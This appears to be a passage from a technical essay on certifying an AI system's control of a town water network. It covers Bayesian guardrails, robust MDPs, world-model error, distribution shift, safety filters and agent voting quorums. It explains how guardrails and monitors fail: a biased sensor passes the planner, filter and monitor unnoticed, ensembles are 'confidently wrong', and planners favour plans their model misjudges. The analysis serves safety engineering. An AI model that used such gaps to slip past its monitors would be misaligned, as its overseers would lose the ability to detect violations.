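With α near zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α near one, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values of α did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. The product rule was about as cautious as a very low α, although its assumptions didn't hold here. Even with the cheating guardrail, many episodes ended in an explosion when the limit was 0.1 per action, because 25 actions at that risk give a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion.

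Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees 95 per cent confidence only when α is below about 0.00005. In practice, with larger values of α, the bound was at or above the true harm probability much more often than the theorem guarantees. But this good overall record came from the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

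### One theory per constraint or one per event

Bengio and colleagues consider only a single kind of harm, but their method can be extended to several constraints by defining harm as "at least k violations". This works because their lemma for the product rule covers any bounded, non-negative function of the theory and the data, and the other rule only needs the true theory to be among those retained.

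With α = 0.004, the town can be 95 per cent confident that it has retained the true theory, provided that theory had a prior probability above 0.08. The retained theories include the blocked main, whose posterior is 0.01. If the town picks a cautious theory for each constraint separately, it bounds each of the twenty violation probabilities at 0.1. These bounds hold together with 95 per cent confidence, because they all hold if the true theory is retained. Without further information about dependence, the bound on the probability of five or more violations is the sum of the twenty bounds divided by five, which is 40 per cent. If the town instead picks the theory with the highest probability of five or more violations, the bound is 4.3 per cent.

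The gap widens when different constraints have different worst theories. If each of the twenty unfavourable candidates threatens a different constraint, the separate bounds are again 0.1 each and the combined limit is again 40 per cent, but the probability of five or more violations is zero under every single theory. The combined limit is higher because each bound assumes a different theory, and the twenty theories cannot all be true together.

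Multiplying the separate bounds can give a joint bound that is too low, because fixing one theory removes the covariance that comes from doubt between theories but leaves any covariance within the true one. If the hospital's and the school's constraints are each violated with probability 0.1, always on the same days because of a blocked main, the probability that both are violated is 0.1, not 0.01. A theory chosen for the joint event already accounts for this covariance, because its probability for that event reflects the storms and shared pipes in that theory.

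The theory that the product rule selects for single failures may assign a very low probability to clusters of failures. Suppose theory A has a posterior of 0.9996, and under it each of twenty constraints fails independently with probability 0.0005. Theory B has a posterior of 0.0004, and under it all twenty fail every day. For any single constraint, the rule selects A, because its posterior times its failure probability is about 0.0005, compared with 0.0004 for B. For the event "at least five violations", the same rule selects B and returns a bound of 1, because the probability of that event under A is only about 1 in 2 trillion.

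A bound of 1 stops the policy altogether, even though the theory behind it is almost certainly false. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems, followed by the computation needed to estimate the posterior and to search for a cautious theory while the system is running. Several constraints would require a separate search for each relevant value of k.

Some of the same researchers have since proposed a guardrail that relies on the average. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to approximate the posterior over the joint truth of many statements. The system withholds an output when the predicted odds of harm from releasing it exceed the odds of harm from withholding it by too much. Because the posterior is joint, an operator could in principle query it directly for the probability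 of five or more violations. However, the safety claim is relative to the posterior and does not cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data. In the town example, the average of 0.043 per cent would fall below a limit of 0.1 per cent, but the cautious bound of 4.3 per cent would exceed it.

### Uncertainty that varies separately in each state

Modellers who face Knightian uncertainty have no posterior, but they can use a *robust Markov decision process*. They specify a set of possible transition probabilities and judge a policy by its performance under the worst member of the set. Grand-Clément traces the idea to 1973, and *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits the modern form to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

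Most of this work assumes *rectangularity*. Suppose an opponent picks the transition probabilities to hurt the policy. The uncertainty set is s-rectangular if the opponent can choose the probabilities out of each state independently of the choices for other states. Under the stronger (s, a)-rectangularity, the opponent can also choose independently for each action. Grand-Clément suggests checking for s-rectangularity by drawing the model as a graph. If an unknown parameter appears on transitions out of two different states, the set is not s-rectangular.

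Uncertainty about a shared pump's strength is not rectangular, because the strength is the same at all times. Suppose the town passes through a busy morning and a quiet night, and the pump's true strength is an unknown number s between 0 and 1. The hospital loses pressure in the morning with probability 0.1 × (1 − s), and the main exceeds its limit at night with probability 0.1 × s. If the two violations are independent for any given s, the probability of at least one is at most 10 per cent, and the probability of both is at most 0.25 per cent. A rectangular set lets the opponent choose a weak pump in the morning and a strong one at night, which raises these maximums to 19 per cent and 1 per cent.

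If weak pumps endangered both constraints, the opponent would choose weak pumps at both times, and rectangularity would not loosen the bound. In either case, treating shared uncertainty as separate does not make the worst-case bound too low, provided each state's range contains the truth. But it does underestimate the risk when a modeller averages over the uncertainty. A Bayesian modeller might give each state its own independent pump, with a 1 per cent chance of a bad one that causes a violation with probability 0.1. The probability of two violations would then be 1 in a million, but if both states share one pump, it is 1 in 10,000.

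Modellers accept the extra caution because rectangular sets are easy to compute with. Dynamic programming can build up the worst case for the whole process state by state. For general sets, even convex ones, Grand-Clément shows that finding the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which coupled uncertainty gives less conservative results but makes the problems harder to solve.

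*Coupled* uncertainty sets restore some of the links between states. In an r-rectangular set, every transition is a known mixture of r shared factors, and each factor varies within its own range. These factors resemble common causes. But Grand-Clément shows that if rewards don't depend on the next state, the worst case is the same as for the matching (s, a)-rectangular set, because one choice of factors is the worst for every state at once. If rewards do depend on the next state, the problem can be NP-hard even with a single factor. This kind of coupling is therefore tractable in exactly the case where it doesn't improve the bound. It would not help with the pump example, where a weak pump is dangerous in the morning and a strong one is dangerous at night.

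*Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) allows narrower, non-rectangular sets, but this weakens the guarantee on how close the computed policy comes to the best one.

Another kind of coupling lets the opponent depart from the expected transition probabilities at most k times in a run. According to *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review, it dates from 2012 and takes its name from the proverb that lightning does not strike twice. In the version that Grand-Clément describes, the policy has access to the number of departures so far, and adding that count to the state makes the problem tractable again.

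This assumption is risky for common causes. A blocked main changes every transition that depends on it, all day. If the twenty constraints come into play one after another and k is two, the set contains no day on which the blockage affects more than two of them. To cover the blocked main, k would have to be twenty, but the day has only twenty transitions, so the limit would no longer exclude anything that the rectangular set allows.

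## When the world model is wrong or the environment has changed

So far, the town's twenty certificates have all been correct, and the only mistakes came from combining them. The union bound avoids those mistakes, but it doesn't help if the certified figure of 0.001 is wrong. All twenty figures come from one world model, so a single false premise, such as a wrong pipe diameter or an outdated demand forecast, can make many of them too low at once. The limits of 2 per cent for any violation and 0.4 per cent for five or more may then be too low as well, because both are calculated from those figures.

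### Splitting a risk by whether the argument is sound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine very small published risk estimates, such as physicists' calculations that a particle collider would not destroy the Earth. A calculation like this gives the probability of a catastrophe on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, A the event that the argument is sound, and ¬A the event that it isn't. Then

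P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. If there is one, we put the probability of the catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

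In the town, X can be any event, such as a loss of pressure at the hospital or five or more violations on one day. A is the event that the world model describes the network well enough and the verifier has made no error. Suppose A is false with probability 0.01, and each constraint then fails independently with probability 0.3. (The blocked main also had a probability of 0.01, but it was one of the candidate models, so the certified 0.001 already included it. Here the certificates leave the danger out.) The real violation probability of each constraint is

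0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.00399

which is about four times the certified one. If the violations are independent when the model is right, the probability of at least one is

0.99 × 0.0198 + 0.01 × (1 − 0.7²⁰) = 0.0296

This is 2.96 per cent, above the supposedly safe 2 per cent. When the model is wrong, five or more constraints fail on 76 per cent of days, so the overall probability of five or more failures is about 0.76 per cent. That is nearly twice the limit of 0.4 per cent. The limit held however the failures depended on each other, as long as the certificates were right.

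The third row below shows what happens if an analyst corrects the single probabilities but still treats the violations as independent:

| Calculation | Each constraint | At least one | Five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates right, violations independent | 0.1% | 1.98% | 1.5 in 100 billion |
| Certificates right, worst dependence for each event | 0.1% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Single probabilities corrected, violations still independent | 0.4% | 7.7% | 1.5 in 100 million |
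| Wrong model as a common cause | 0.4% | 2.96% | 0.76% |

That analyst overstates the probability of at least one violation by a factor of 2.6 and understates the probability of five or more by a factor of about 500,000.

If the town has no idea what happens when the model is wrong, it can assume that the event it fears is certain in that case. This adds at most P(¬A), here 1 per cent, to the old limit, giving 3 per cent for any violation and 1.4 per cent for five or more. The town should add the 1 per cent only once, to the limit for the event it cares about. Adding it to each of the twenty certificates and then applying the union bound counts the same wrong model twenty times and gives 22 per cent for any violation.

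Stricter certificates do little to reduce the risk from a wrong model. With certificates of 0.00005 each, the union bound gives a total risk of 0.1 per cent, but the same 1 per cent chance of a wrong model raises the actual total to about 1.1 per cent. To keep the probability of five or more violations below one in a million, the town would have to reduce the chance of such a wrong model to below about 1 in 760,000.

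### How often arguments fail

The 0.01 in the example is invented, and nobody has a good way to measure the real figure. Ord and colleagues look at retractions of medical papers, which occur at a raw rate of about 6 in 100,000. A statistical analysis they cite estimates that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They regard a retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flaws never lead to a retraction. Retraction rates are only a loose guide to world models, because engineers would probably check a certified model more thoroughly than reviewers check a paper, but the model may also contain thousands of separate assumptions.

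Small chances of error add up over a long argument. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, put the risk of a particular disaster below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one, far greater than the risk it was meant to bound. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe the outcome if the Earth had been destroyed.

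Their corrected estimate was less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. This illustrates an objection that Ord and colleagues consider, that a flaw could just as well mean the true risk is smaller. They reply that when the stated probability is extremely low, practically any other value is higher. For the hospital, the true probability can be at most 0.001 lower than the stated one, but up to 0.999 higher. The reply is somewhat weaker for certificates than for estimates, because a certificate gives an upper bound. If the probability in the model is really 0.0002, an error that triples it still leaves it below the certified 0.001.

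Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory (T), its model (M) and its calculations (C), and write the probability that all three are in order as

P(T, M, C) = P(T) P(M | T) P(C)

For the water network, the theory is the physics of flow in pipes, the model includes the pipe map and the demand forecast, and the calculations are those the verifier performs. A machine-checked proof makes the last factor almost 1 but does not change the other two, and all twenty certificates depend on both. Calculation errors can also have a common cause. In 1993, an arithmetic fault in Intel's Pentium chip affected 3 to 5 million processors.

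The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is an example of a wrong model built on a good theory. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction of lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Separate safety certificates for the islands and the boat would both have been wrong if they had relied on the predicted yield.

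### When none of the candidates is true

A Bayesian verifier averages over many candidate models, which helps only if one of them is close enough to the truth. Under *misspecification*, none of them describes the real process. The bounds of Bengio and colleagues don't cover this case because they assume that the true theory is a candidate. With independent observations, the posterior settles on the candidates with the lowest *relative entropy* to the true process. Relative entropy measures how badly a candidate predicts typical data, so a candidate can have low relative entropy and still be wrong about rare violations.

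Suppose that demand for water is actually high on half of all mornings, and the hospital loses pressure on 1 per cent of days, regardless of demand. Candidate A predicts demand correctly but puts the probability of losing pressure at 0.1 per cent. Candidate B has the correct probability of losing pressure but predicts high demand on 70 per cent of mornings. The relative entropy is about 0.014 for A and 0.087 for B, because every morning provides evidence about demand while violations are rare. If the two start with equal probabilities, then after a year the posterior will typically favour A by more than a million to one. The verifier will then certify the hospital's daily risk as 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the true figure, and more data will only increase the posterior probability of A.

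Picking a cautious theory doesn't solve this, because with α = 0.004 the rule of Bengio and colleagues drops B once its posterior falls below 1 in 250. But an engineer can still notice the problem by comparing A with the record, and not just with B. The hospital will lose pressure three or four times in an average year, while under A the probability of three or more losses in a year is only about 0.6 per cent.

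Ord and colleagues recommend checking a theory of rare disasters against smaller accidents, whose frequency it usually also predicts and which are common enough to count. Days with five violations are too rare for the town to wait for, so it can count days with two instead. If the certificates are right and the violations are independent, such a day should come about once in 15 years. Two of them in the first year would be strong evidence that one of these assumptions is false, but wouldn't show which one.

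### A model that may fail at each step

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose someone has proved that a policy satisfies its specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. Then we should believe that the policy satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

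Whether this is true depends on what "per step" means. The probability of n steps without an error is the product of n factors, each the probability that a step is error-free given that all earlier steps were. If the chance of an error at each step *given no earlier error* is at most ε, every factor is at least 1 − ε and the formula holds. Independent errors with probability at most ε at each step meet this condition, but it doesn't require independence.

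If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the formula (1 − ε)^n can fail. Suppose a worker flushes the pipes during one randomly chosen hour of a twenty-hour day, and the model leaves flushing out. The model then has a 0.05 probability of being wrong in any given hour. The formula gives a 36 per cent chance of a day without errors, but every day has an error. With only the overall limit, the most we can guarantee is the union bound, which puts the probability of no errors at 1 − nε or higher, here zero. The difference between the two formulas is negligible when nε is small. With 24 hourly steps and ε = 0.0001, both give 99.76 per cent.

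Dependence over time can also make the formula too pessimistic. The model may be wrong at every step or at none, depending on whether it has a single pipe diameter right, just as the state of one main determined the outcome on all 1,000 days in Burwick. The probability of no error is then 1 − ε, however long the policy runs.

The larger difficulty is estimating ε. If errors come in long spells, a thousand correct steps in one mild summer are closer to one independent observation than to a thousand, and they are little evidence of how likely the model is to be wrong in a drought.

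The footnote's reasoning also applies to several constraints together. If someone has proved that none of the twenty violations can occur in the model, all twenty constraints hold as long as the model makes no error, which has probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. But the formula does not limit what can happen after an error, so the upper bound on the probability that all twenty violations occur together is the same as the bound for any one of them, 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

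The footnote is part of a reply to critics who argue that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include uncertainty about itself. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans that endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. They add that every strategy for safe AI depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

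The second answer shows at most that accurate prediction is possible, not that people could inspect the model making the predictions. The third is a good response to someone who would rather rely on testing, since testing also assumes that the test conditions resemble the real ones. The third answer doesn't make a false premise less likely, but explicit premises help people find common causes. The town's engineers can list the premises and mark which certificates depend on each one. If eighteen of the twenty certificates depend on the same survey of the pipes, the engineers know to check that survey first.

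### Distribution shift

A premise can also be true when the engineers build the model and become false later. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which people build or test a model and those in which they use it. Dalrymple and colleagues write that we should assume it will occur, since powerful AI is likely to create new situations. In their example, a self-driving car has covered a million miles without a test driver stepping in, but that record may no longer apply if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. Similarly, households might learn that the AI keeps the pressure high all day and start watering their gardens at noon.

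A shift can be described by a *severity variable* s, such as how far demand exceeds the forecast. Each constraint has a violation probability pᵢ(s) that depends on it. If g(s) is the probability of severity s, then

P(N ≥ k) = Σ g(s) P(N ≥ k | s)

Violations that are independent at every fixed severity can still be dependent overall, just as they can when it is uncertain which candidate model is correct. In the earlier example, whether the model is wrong is a severity variable with only two values.

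Suppose a shift raises all twenty violation probabilities from 0.001 to 0.01. If the violations are independent at the new severity, the probability of at least one rises from 1.98 to 18.2 per cent, about ninefold. The probability of five or more rises about 90,000-fold, to 1.4 in a million, because it scales with roughly the fifth power of the individual probabilities. A shift that looks moderate in each certificate can therefore make clusters of violations far more likely.

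Some constraints may become less likely to be violated at the same time. In a heatwave, high demand lowers the pressure everywhere, which threatens the hospital but protects the old cast-iron main. Suppose twelve of the violation probabilities rise to 0.02, three fall to 0.0001 and five don't change. The expected number of violations rises from 0.02 to about 0.245. The three that fall reduce it by less than 0.003, since each was only 0.001 to begin with. The probability of five or more violations is still about 170,000 times higher than before.

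The opposite movements matter more when an engineer describes all shifts with one number. On cold nights with little demand, the cast-iron main is in danger and the hospital is safe. A severity scale that runs from "normal" to "bad" can't represent both this case and its opposite. The scale needs at least two bad ends, with positive dependence among the constraints at the same end and negative dependence between constraints at opposite ends.

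### How planning finds the model's errors

A model that is right about most plans may still be wrong about the plan the system chooses. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a planner has 1,000 candidate plans for the day, each with a 0.1 probability of breaking the hospital's constraint. The model predicts this probability correctly for 999 plans but predicts 0.0005 for the last. A test on a randomly chosen plan will find the error one time in a thousand, but a planner that accepts only plans with a predicted violation probability of at most 0.001 will choose the misjudged plan every time.

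P(¬A) therefore depends on how the planner chose the policy as well as on the model. A verifier that uses the same model can't correct the choice, because it repeats the error that made the plan attractive. Planning can also turn one error into a common cause of several failures. If the model overstates how much water the old main can carry, the cheapest plan may send most of the town's supply through it. The hospital, the school and the tower would then all depend on the part of the network that the model describes least accurately.

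Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) report a possible case of this in *stable-worldmodel*. They trained five methods on the same recorded demonstrations of Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. Four succeeded in 75 to 94 per cent of attempts, but the fifth, a planner called TD-MPC2, succeeded in only 12 per cent. TD-MPC2 normally collects new data as it learns, which it couldn't do here. Maes and colleagues conjecture that it generated actions unlike any in the demonstrations and that its predictions for those actions were wrong.

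*Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) separates errors about movement from errors about the constraints. Its planner samples many candidate plans and filters them by each constraint in order of priority. If no plan passes a filter, the planner keeps those that break that constraint least. In one test, a point had to reach a goal while avoiding a round obstacle and staying inside a square. With an exact model, the planner reached the goal without a violation in all five runs. When the model's speed was wrong by 80 per cent, it still reached the goal but broke constraints in three of the five runs, although it had the exact positions of the obstacle and the boundary.

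Errors in estimating the constraints had the opposite effect. When noise distorted the estimated distances to the obstacle and the boundary, or a learned estimator had data from only half of the area, the planner stayed safe but never reached the goal. One likely reason is that the planner scores each plan by its worst step, so random noise makes most plans look worse than they are. A wrong speed makes dangerous plans look safe. The test shows that the two kinds of error can have opposite effects, but five runs per condition are too few to establish how often they do.

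Under the speed error, the path cut into the obstacle and left the square, violating both constraints. This is the closest these experiments come to a common-cause failure, since one false assumption about movement caused violations of two separate constraints. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues don't report how many runs had both violations.

### Two constraints under a learned model

In their main experiments, Roldan Sanchez and colleagues used a version of Push-T with two constraints in deliberate conflict. The agent should stay in a lane, but an obstacle blocks it. In one set of runs, the planner had the exact state of the simulation. In the other, it relied on DINO-WM, a world model that predicts future images in compressed form, and on small networks that estimated from those predictions whether a plan would break each constraint. Progress on the task always had the highest priority, and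 each row covers 20 runs:

| Constraint with the higher priority | Model | Share of time in the obstacle | Share of time outside the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Exact | 0.5% | 64.8% |
| Obstacle | Learned | 10.4% | 66.4% |
| Lane | Exact | 44.0% | 10.3% |
| Lane | Learned | 54.3% | 3.2% |

The learned model was associated with about twenty times more violations of the protected constraint when the obstacle had priority, but fewer when the lane had priority. The results varied widely between runs (the 10.4 per cent has a standard deviation of 17.4 points), so neither change is estimated precisely. Still, they suggest that a worse model may not raise every violation rate.

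Each of these rates covers only one constraint, so together they only bound how often the agent violated both at once. By the Fréchet bounds, the agent in the second row may have done so between zero and 10.4 per cent of the time. Even a joint count would be limited evidence here because the constraints conflict, and a planner that gives up one to save the other will tend to produce negative dependence. To find evidence of common causes, an experimenter would need constraints that a good plan can satisfy together.

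Another of their experiments comes closer to this, because its two constraints, avoiding an obstacle and staying inside an outer boundary, don't conflict. A planner that ignored both constraints spent 12.0 per cent of the time in the obstacle and 41.0 per cent outside the boundary. When Roldan Sanchez and colleagues added a detector that flagged states unlike its training data, these figures fell to 8.9 and 32.6 per cent. Unfamiliar states may therefore have contributed to both kinds of violation, but the detector was trained on safe states, so it may instead have learned to recognise violations. It made almost no difference to a planner that already took the constraints into account (8.7 to 8.4 per cent for the obstacle, 20.4 to 20.5 for the boundary). This experiment also has no figure for simultaneous violations.

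### Changed surroundings and confident errors

Maes and colleagues tested how three learned world models perform under changes not seen in training. In the unchanged block-pushing task Push-T, planners using LeWM and PLDM each succeeded in 50.8 per cent of attempts, and a planner using DINO-WM succeeded in 20 per cent. Changing the background colour, which has no effect on how the block moves, reduced the success rate to 6 per cent for LeWM and PLDM and to 10 per cent for DINO-WM. A shift can also affect models in different directions. When the agent had a new shape, LeWM's success rate fell to 26 per cent while PLDM's rose slightly to 52 per cent.

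These are rates of task success, so the benchmark did not measure constraint violations, whether single or simultaneous. A failed attempt may be harmless, for example if the block stops short of its target. But the background colour affects the model's input at every moment, so a policy that had to respect twenty constraints would risk violating each of them while relying on the same distorted picture of the scene.

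Measuring how far the model's predictions are from what actually happens may not reliably detect such failures. Maes and colleagues compared prediction errors in successful and failed plans, with 256 runs in each of four settings, ranging from familiar demonstrations to random movements with many visual changes. The errors grew as the settings became less familiar, but within each setting, the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

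Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, have more success with prediction error, using it to adjust a *safety filter*, which overrides a robot's planned action when it estimates that the action will lead to failure. The filter is trained inside a world model, so its estimates may be wrong if the model is wrong. At each step, the method compares the state that the model predicted with the state inferred from the latest camera image. It uses the recent errors to set a radius around the next predicted state, and the filter acts on the most dangerous state within that radius, so larger errors make it more cautious.

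In Cao and Bansal's first test, a simulated car has to avoid obstacles. The world model learned from 1,500 journeys on normal ground, but the test course has a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. Three existing filters failed to prevent a crash. One of them, UNISafe, treats disagreement within an ensemble of predictors as a warning. The disagreement was no greater inside the slippery zone than outside, and Cao and Bansal call the ensemble "confidently wrong". Another, ACoFi, checks whether its danger estimates are consistent with each other, but it had learned all of them in the same wrong model, so they agreed. The new filter detected the prediction error as the car entered the zone and steered the car away in time.

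This is a problem for any attempt to estimate dependence from an ensemble. If all the networks share the same false premise, they will agree about every violation probability, and the estimated covariance between violations will be close to zero. Agreement is evidence of safety only if the networks would have made different mistakes. (The same question arises for a second world model used as a check.)

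Cao and Bansal then simulated a robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With an ordinary, imperfect world model, the new filter had the fewest failures. When they changed the model's time step or delayed its camera images, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but the robot often stalled without finishing the task. The new filter had the highest success rate under these conditions, and far fewer failures than the remaining two filters.

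Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws with each filter in each of three conditions, for 480 runs. When a sudden jerk threw the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many of the failures. When the camera images were ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) old, the best of the older filters prevented half as many failures as the new one.

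The two studies are compatible. Maes and colleagues asked whether the prediction error over a whole run separates successful plans from failed ones, while Cao and Bansal used the error at each step to decide when to be careful. A filter can benefit from a signal that often gives false alarms, as long as they don't stop the robot from working. The filter also needs reliable observations, since it measures the model's error against them.

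Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but they don't prove safety. With their settings for the simulated arm, the fraction of steps on which this happens is at most 0.3 + 17/T, with probability at least 95 per cent, where T is the number of steps. Over 100 steps, this allows up to 47 steps on which the radius is too small. The theorem doesn't limit how those steps cluster, so they could all fall when the arm is next to the vase. It also assumes that the new run is statistically like the calibration runs, which distribution shift can make false.

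Each of these tasks had only one criterion for failure (the car hit an obstacle, the vase fell over, or the tomato missed the bin), so the experiments measured only single violations. A joint test could use the same slippery course but also require the car to stay on the road and keep its distance from a pedestrian. The extra speed would make the world model's predictions wrong for all three constraints, and the experimenters could count how many constraints the car violated in each run.

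## One faulty sensor behind many constraints

Cao and Bansal's safety filter detected the slippery ground because its camera images were right and its world model was wrong. Conversely, a model may describe the town's water network perfectly but receive false data from a faulty sensor, and many constraints may depend on that sensor.

### How a false reading passes every check

Suppose the policy relies on one pressure sensor at the main pumping station. The policy aims for 4 bar there, and the hospital has enough pressure as long as the station stays above 3.5 bar. Then the sensor starts to read 1 bar too high.

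The true pressure is 4 bar, but the sensor reads 5, and the system updates its estimate of the network's state to match. Because the estimated pressure is higher than necessary, the planner slows the pumps until the sensor reads 4, which leaves the true pressure at 3. The safety filter checks each command by predicting the pressure at the hospital from the same estimate, so it lets the commands through. The monitor compares that estimate with the hospital's limit and records no violation.

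By then the data look normal, because the policy has brought the false reading back to its target. A filter that flags prediction errors could react to the initial jump from 4 to 5 bar, but it would have little chance of detecting a bias that grew by 0.01 bar a day.

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, says that a system must distinguish estimated quantities from confirmed outcomes. In its example, a robot's gripper closes without securing a cup, so a closed gripper doesn't confirm that the robot is holding anything. The town's monitor has only an estimate, and confirmation would have to come from a gauge at the hospital or a phone call from a ward.

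This also weakens the earlier advice to count days with two violations as a warning of larger clusters. If the monitor uses the faulty sensor, the days when that sensor causes several violations are missing from the record.

### Separate programs with one input

Suppose three firms wrote the planner, the filter and the monitor in three programming languages. A programming error in one would then be less likely to appear in the others, but all three would still start from a pressure that is wrong by 1 bar. A formal proof that the filter is correct would not remove this error, because the filter would still compute its estimates from the wrong pressure.

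Separate channels can share a part inside one instrument. An aircraft's angle-of-attack sensor uses a small vane to measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)* describes a sensor with two electrical outputs, one for the computer that manages stall warnings and one for the unit that calculates air data. Gears link both outputs to the same vane, so a stuck vane gives both devices the same wrong angle.

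In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) study AI agents that vote on risky operations, such as shutting down a copy of a database. They measure how well the vote withstands shared faults by finding the smallest number of root faults that together reach enough agents to approve an action. If three votes out of five are enough and three agents read the same outdated data, the number is one. If two agents must both agree and they use separate interfaces, the number is two, but it drops to one if someone discovers that both interfaces query the same database.

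He and Yu prove from their definitions that adding reviewers can't raise the count if the required number of approvals stays the same, because any group that could approve an action before still can. They programmed the spread of faults into their simulations, so the simulations aren't evidence of how often real reviewers fail together.

In the town, one faulty sensor is enough to cause a violation that nobody notices. If the monitor had its own gauge at the hospital, an unnoticed violation would require two faults. The hospital would still lose pressure unless the filter used the second gauge as well.

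### Wrong on one day in 10,000

Suppose the sensor is biased on 1 day in 10,000 and feeds eight of the twenty constraints, including the hospital's, the school's and the fire service's. If the bias breaks all eight, the probability that they all fail on the same day is at least 1 in 10,000, whatever the figures on their separate certificates. Multiplying eight certified probabilities of 0.001, as if the failures were independent, gives 10⁻²⁴.

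If the verifier's model includes the sensor fault, each of the eight certified figures must be at least 0.0001, so the fault uses a tenth of the 0.001 allowed for each constraint. If the model assumes perfect readings, the certificates omit the risk from the fault, and stricter certificates would not reduce it.

If the certificates do include the fault, each constraint's total violation probability is exactly 0.001, and everything except the sensor acts independently, then at least one violation occurs on 1.91 per cent of days, compared with 1.98 per cent under full independence. Noticing that difference would take many years of records. But the probability of five or more violations in one day is 1 in 10,000, about 6.5 million times the figure under full independence.

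The correlation between any two of the eight violations is about 0.1, the same as in the town whose main may be blocked. But eight or more violations on one day are about 24 times more likely here, because the sensor's bias always breaks all eight constraints, while a blocked main breaks each one with probability 0.1.

If the bias were milder, so that on a biased day each of the eight constraints failed independently with probability one half, the probability of five or more violations would fall to about 1 in 27,000.

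### A variable for the sensor's health

The remedy within the model is to make the sensor's health a variable, H. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, H is a shared *parent* of the eight violations, which means that arrows lead from it to each of them. (The reading, the estimate and the pumps lie in between.) H works like the severity variable for a distribution shift. If the violations are independent for any given condition h of the sensor, then

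P(V₁ and … and V₈) = Σ P(h) P(V₁ | h) × … × P(V₈ | h)

where the sum runs over the possible conditions. With only two, healthy and biased, the biased term is 0.0001 × 1⁸, or 1 in 10,000.

The model also needs one variable for the true pressure and another for the reading. The policy receives only the reading, but the verifier must test the hospital's constraint against the true pressure. If it tests the constraint against the reading, a biased sensor never causes a violation in the model, and adding H changes nothing.

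Like the severity scale, H may need a bad value at each end. A sensor that reads too low makes the policy raise the pressure, which endangers the cast-iron main instead of the hospital. "Reads high" and "reads low" therefore need separate probabilities and separate lists of threatened constraints.

Sensor faults also tend to last until someone finds them. Rausand and Lundteigen state in their lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, that a sudden shared fault found only by regular testing has lasted half the test interval on average. Suppose the town's sensor develops a bias about once in 100,000 days, and an engineer checks it against a reference gauge every 20 days. A bias then lasts ten days on average, which gives the figure of 1 biased day in 10,000. Testing every two days would cut this to 1 in 100,000 and make eight simultaneous violations ten times less likely.

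### One event in the fault tree

Engineers often do this calculation with a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from an unwanted "top event" and works back to its causes. An AND gate means the event above it requires all the events below it, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

Let the top event be the failure of all eight constraints. Under an AND gate are the eight violations, and under each violation is an OR gate. Constraint i fails if the sensor is biased, which we call S, or for a reason of its own, Cᵢ, which has a probability of about 0.0009. The sensor now appears eight times in the tree. A program that treats these as eight independent events will multiply eight probabilities of 0.001. But S is a single event, so the tree simplifies to

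(S or C₁) and (S or C₂) and … and (S or C₈) = S or (C₁ and C₂ and … and C₈)

In the simplified tree, S appears once, directly below the top event. The two ways of counting give these results for the eight constraints:

| Event | Sensor counted as eight separate events | Sensor counted once |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the eight fails | 0.80% | 0.73% |
| All eight fail | 10⁻²⁴ | 1 in 10,000 |

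A *minimal cut set* is a set of basic events that together are enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any one were removed. Here S alone is a minimal cut set, which an engineer can see from the tree's structure before estimating any probabilities.

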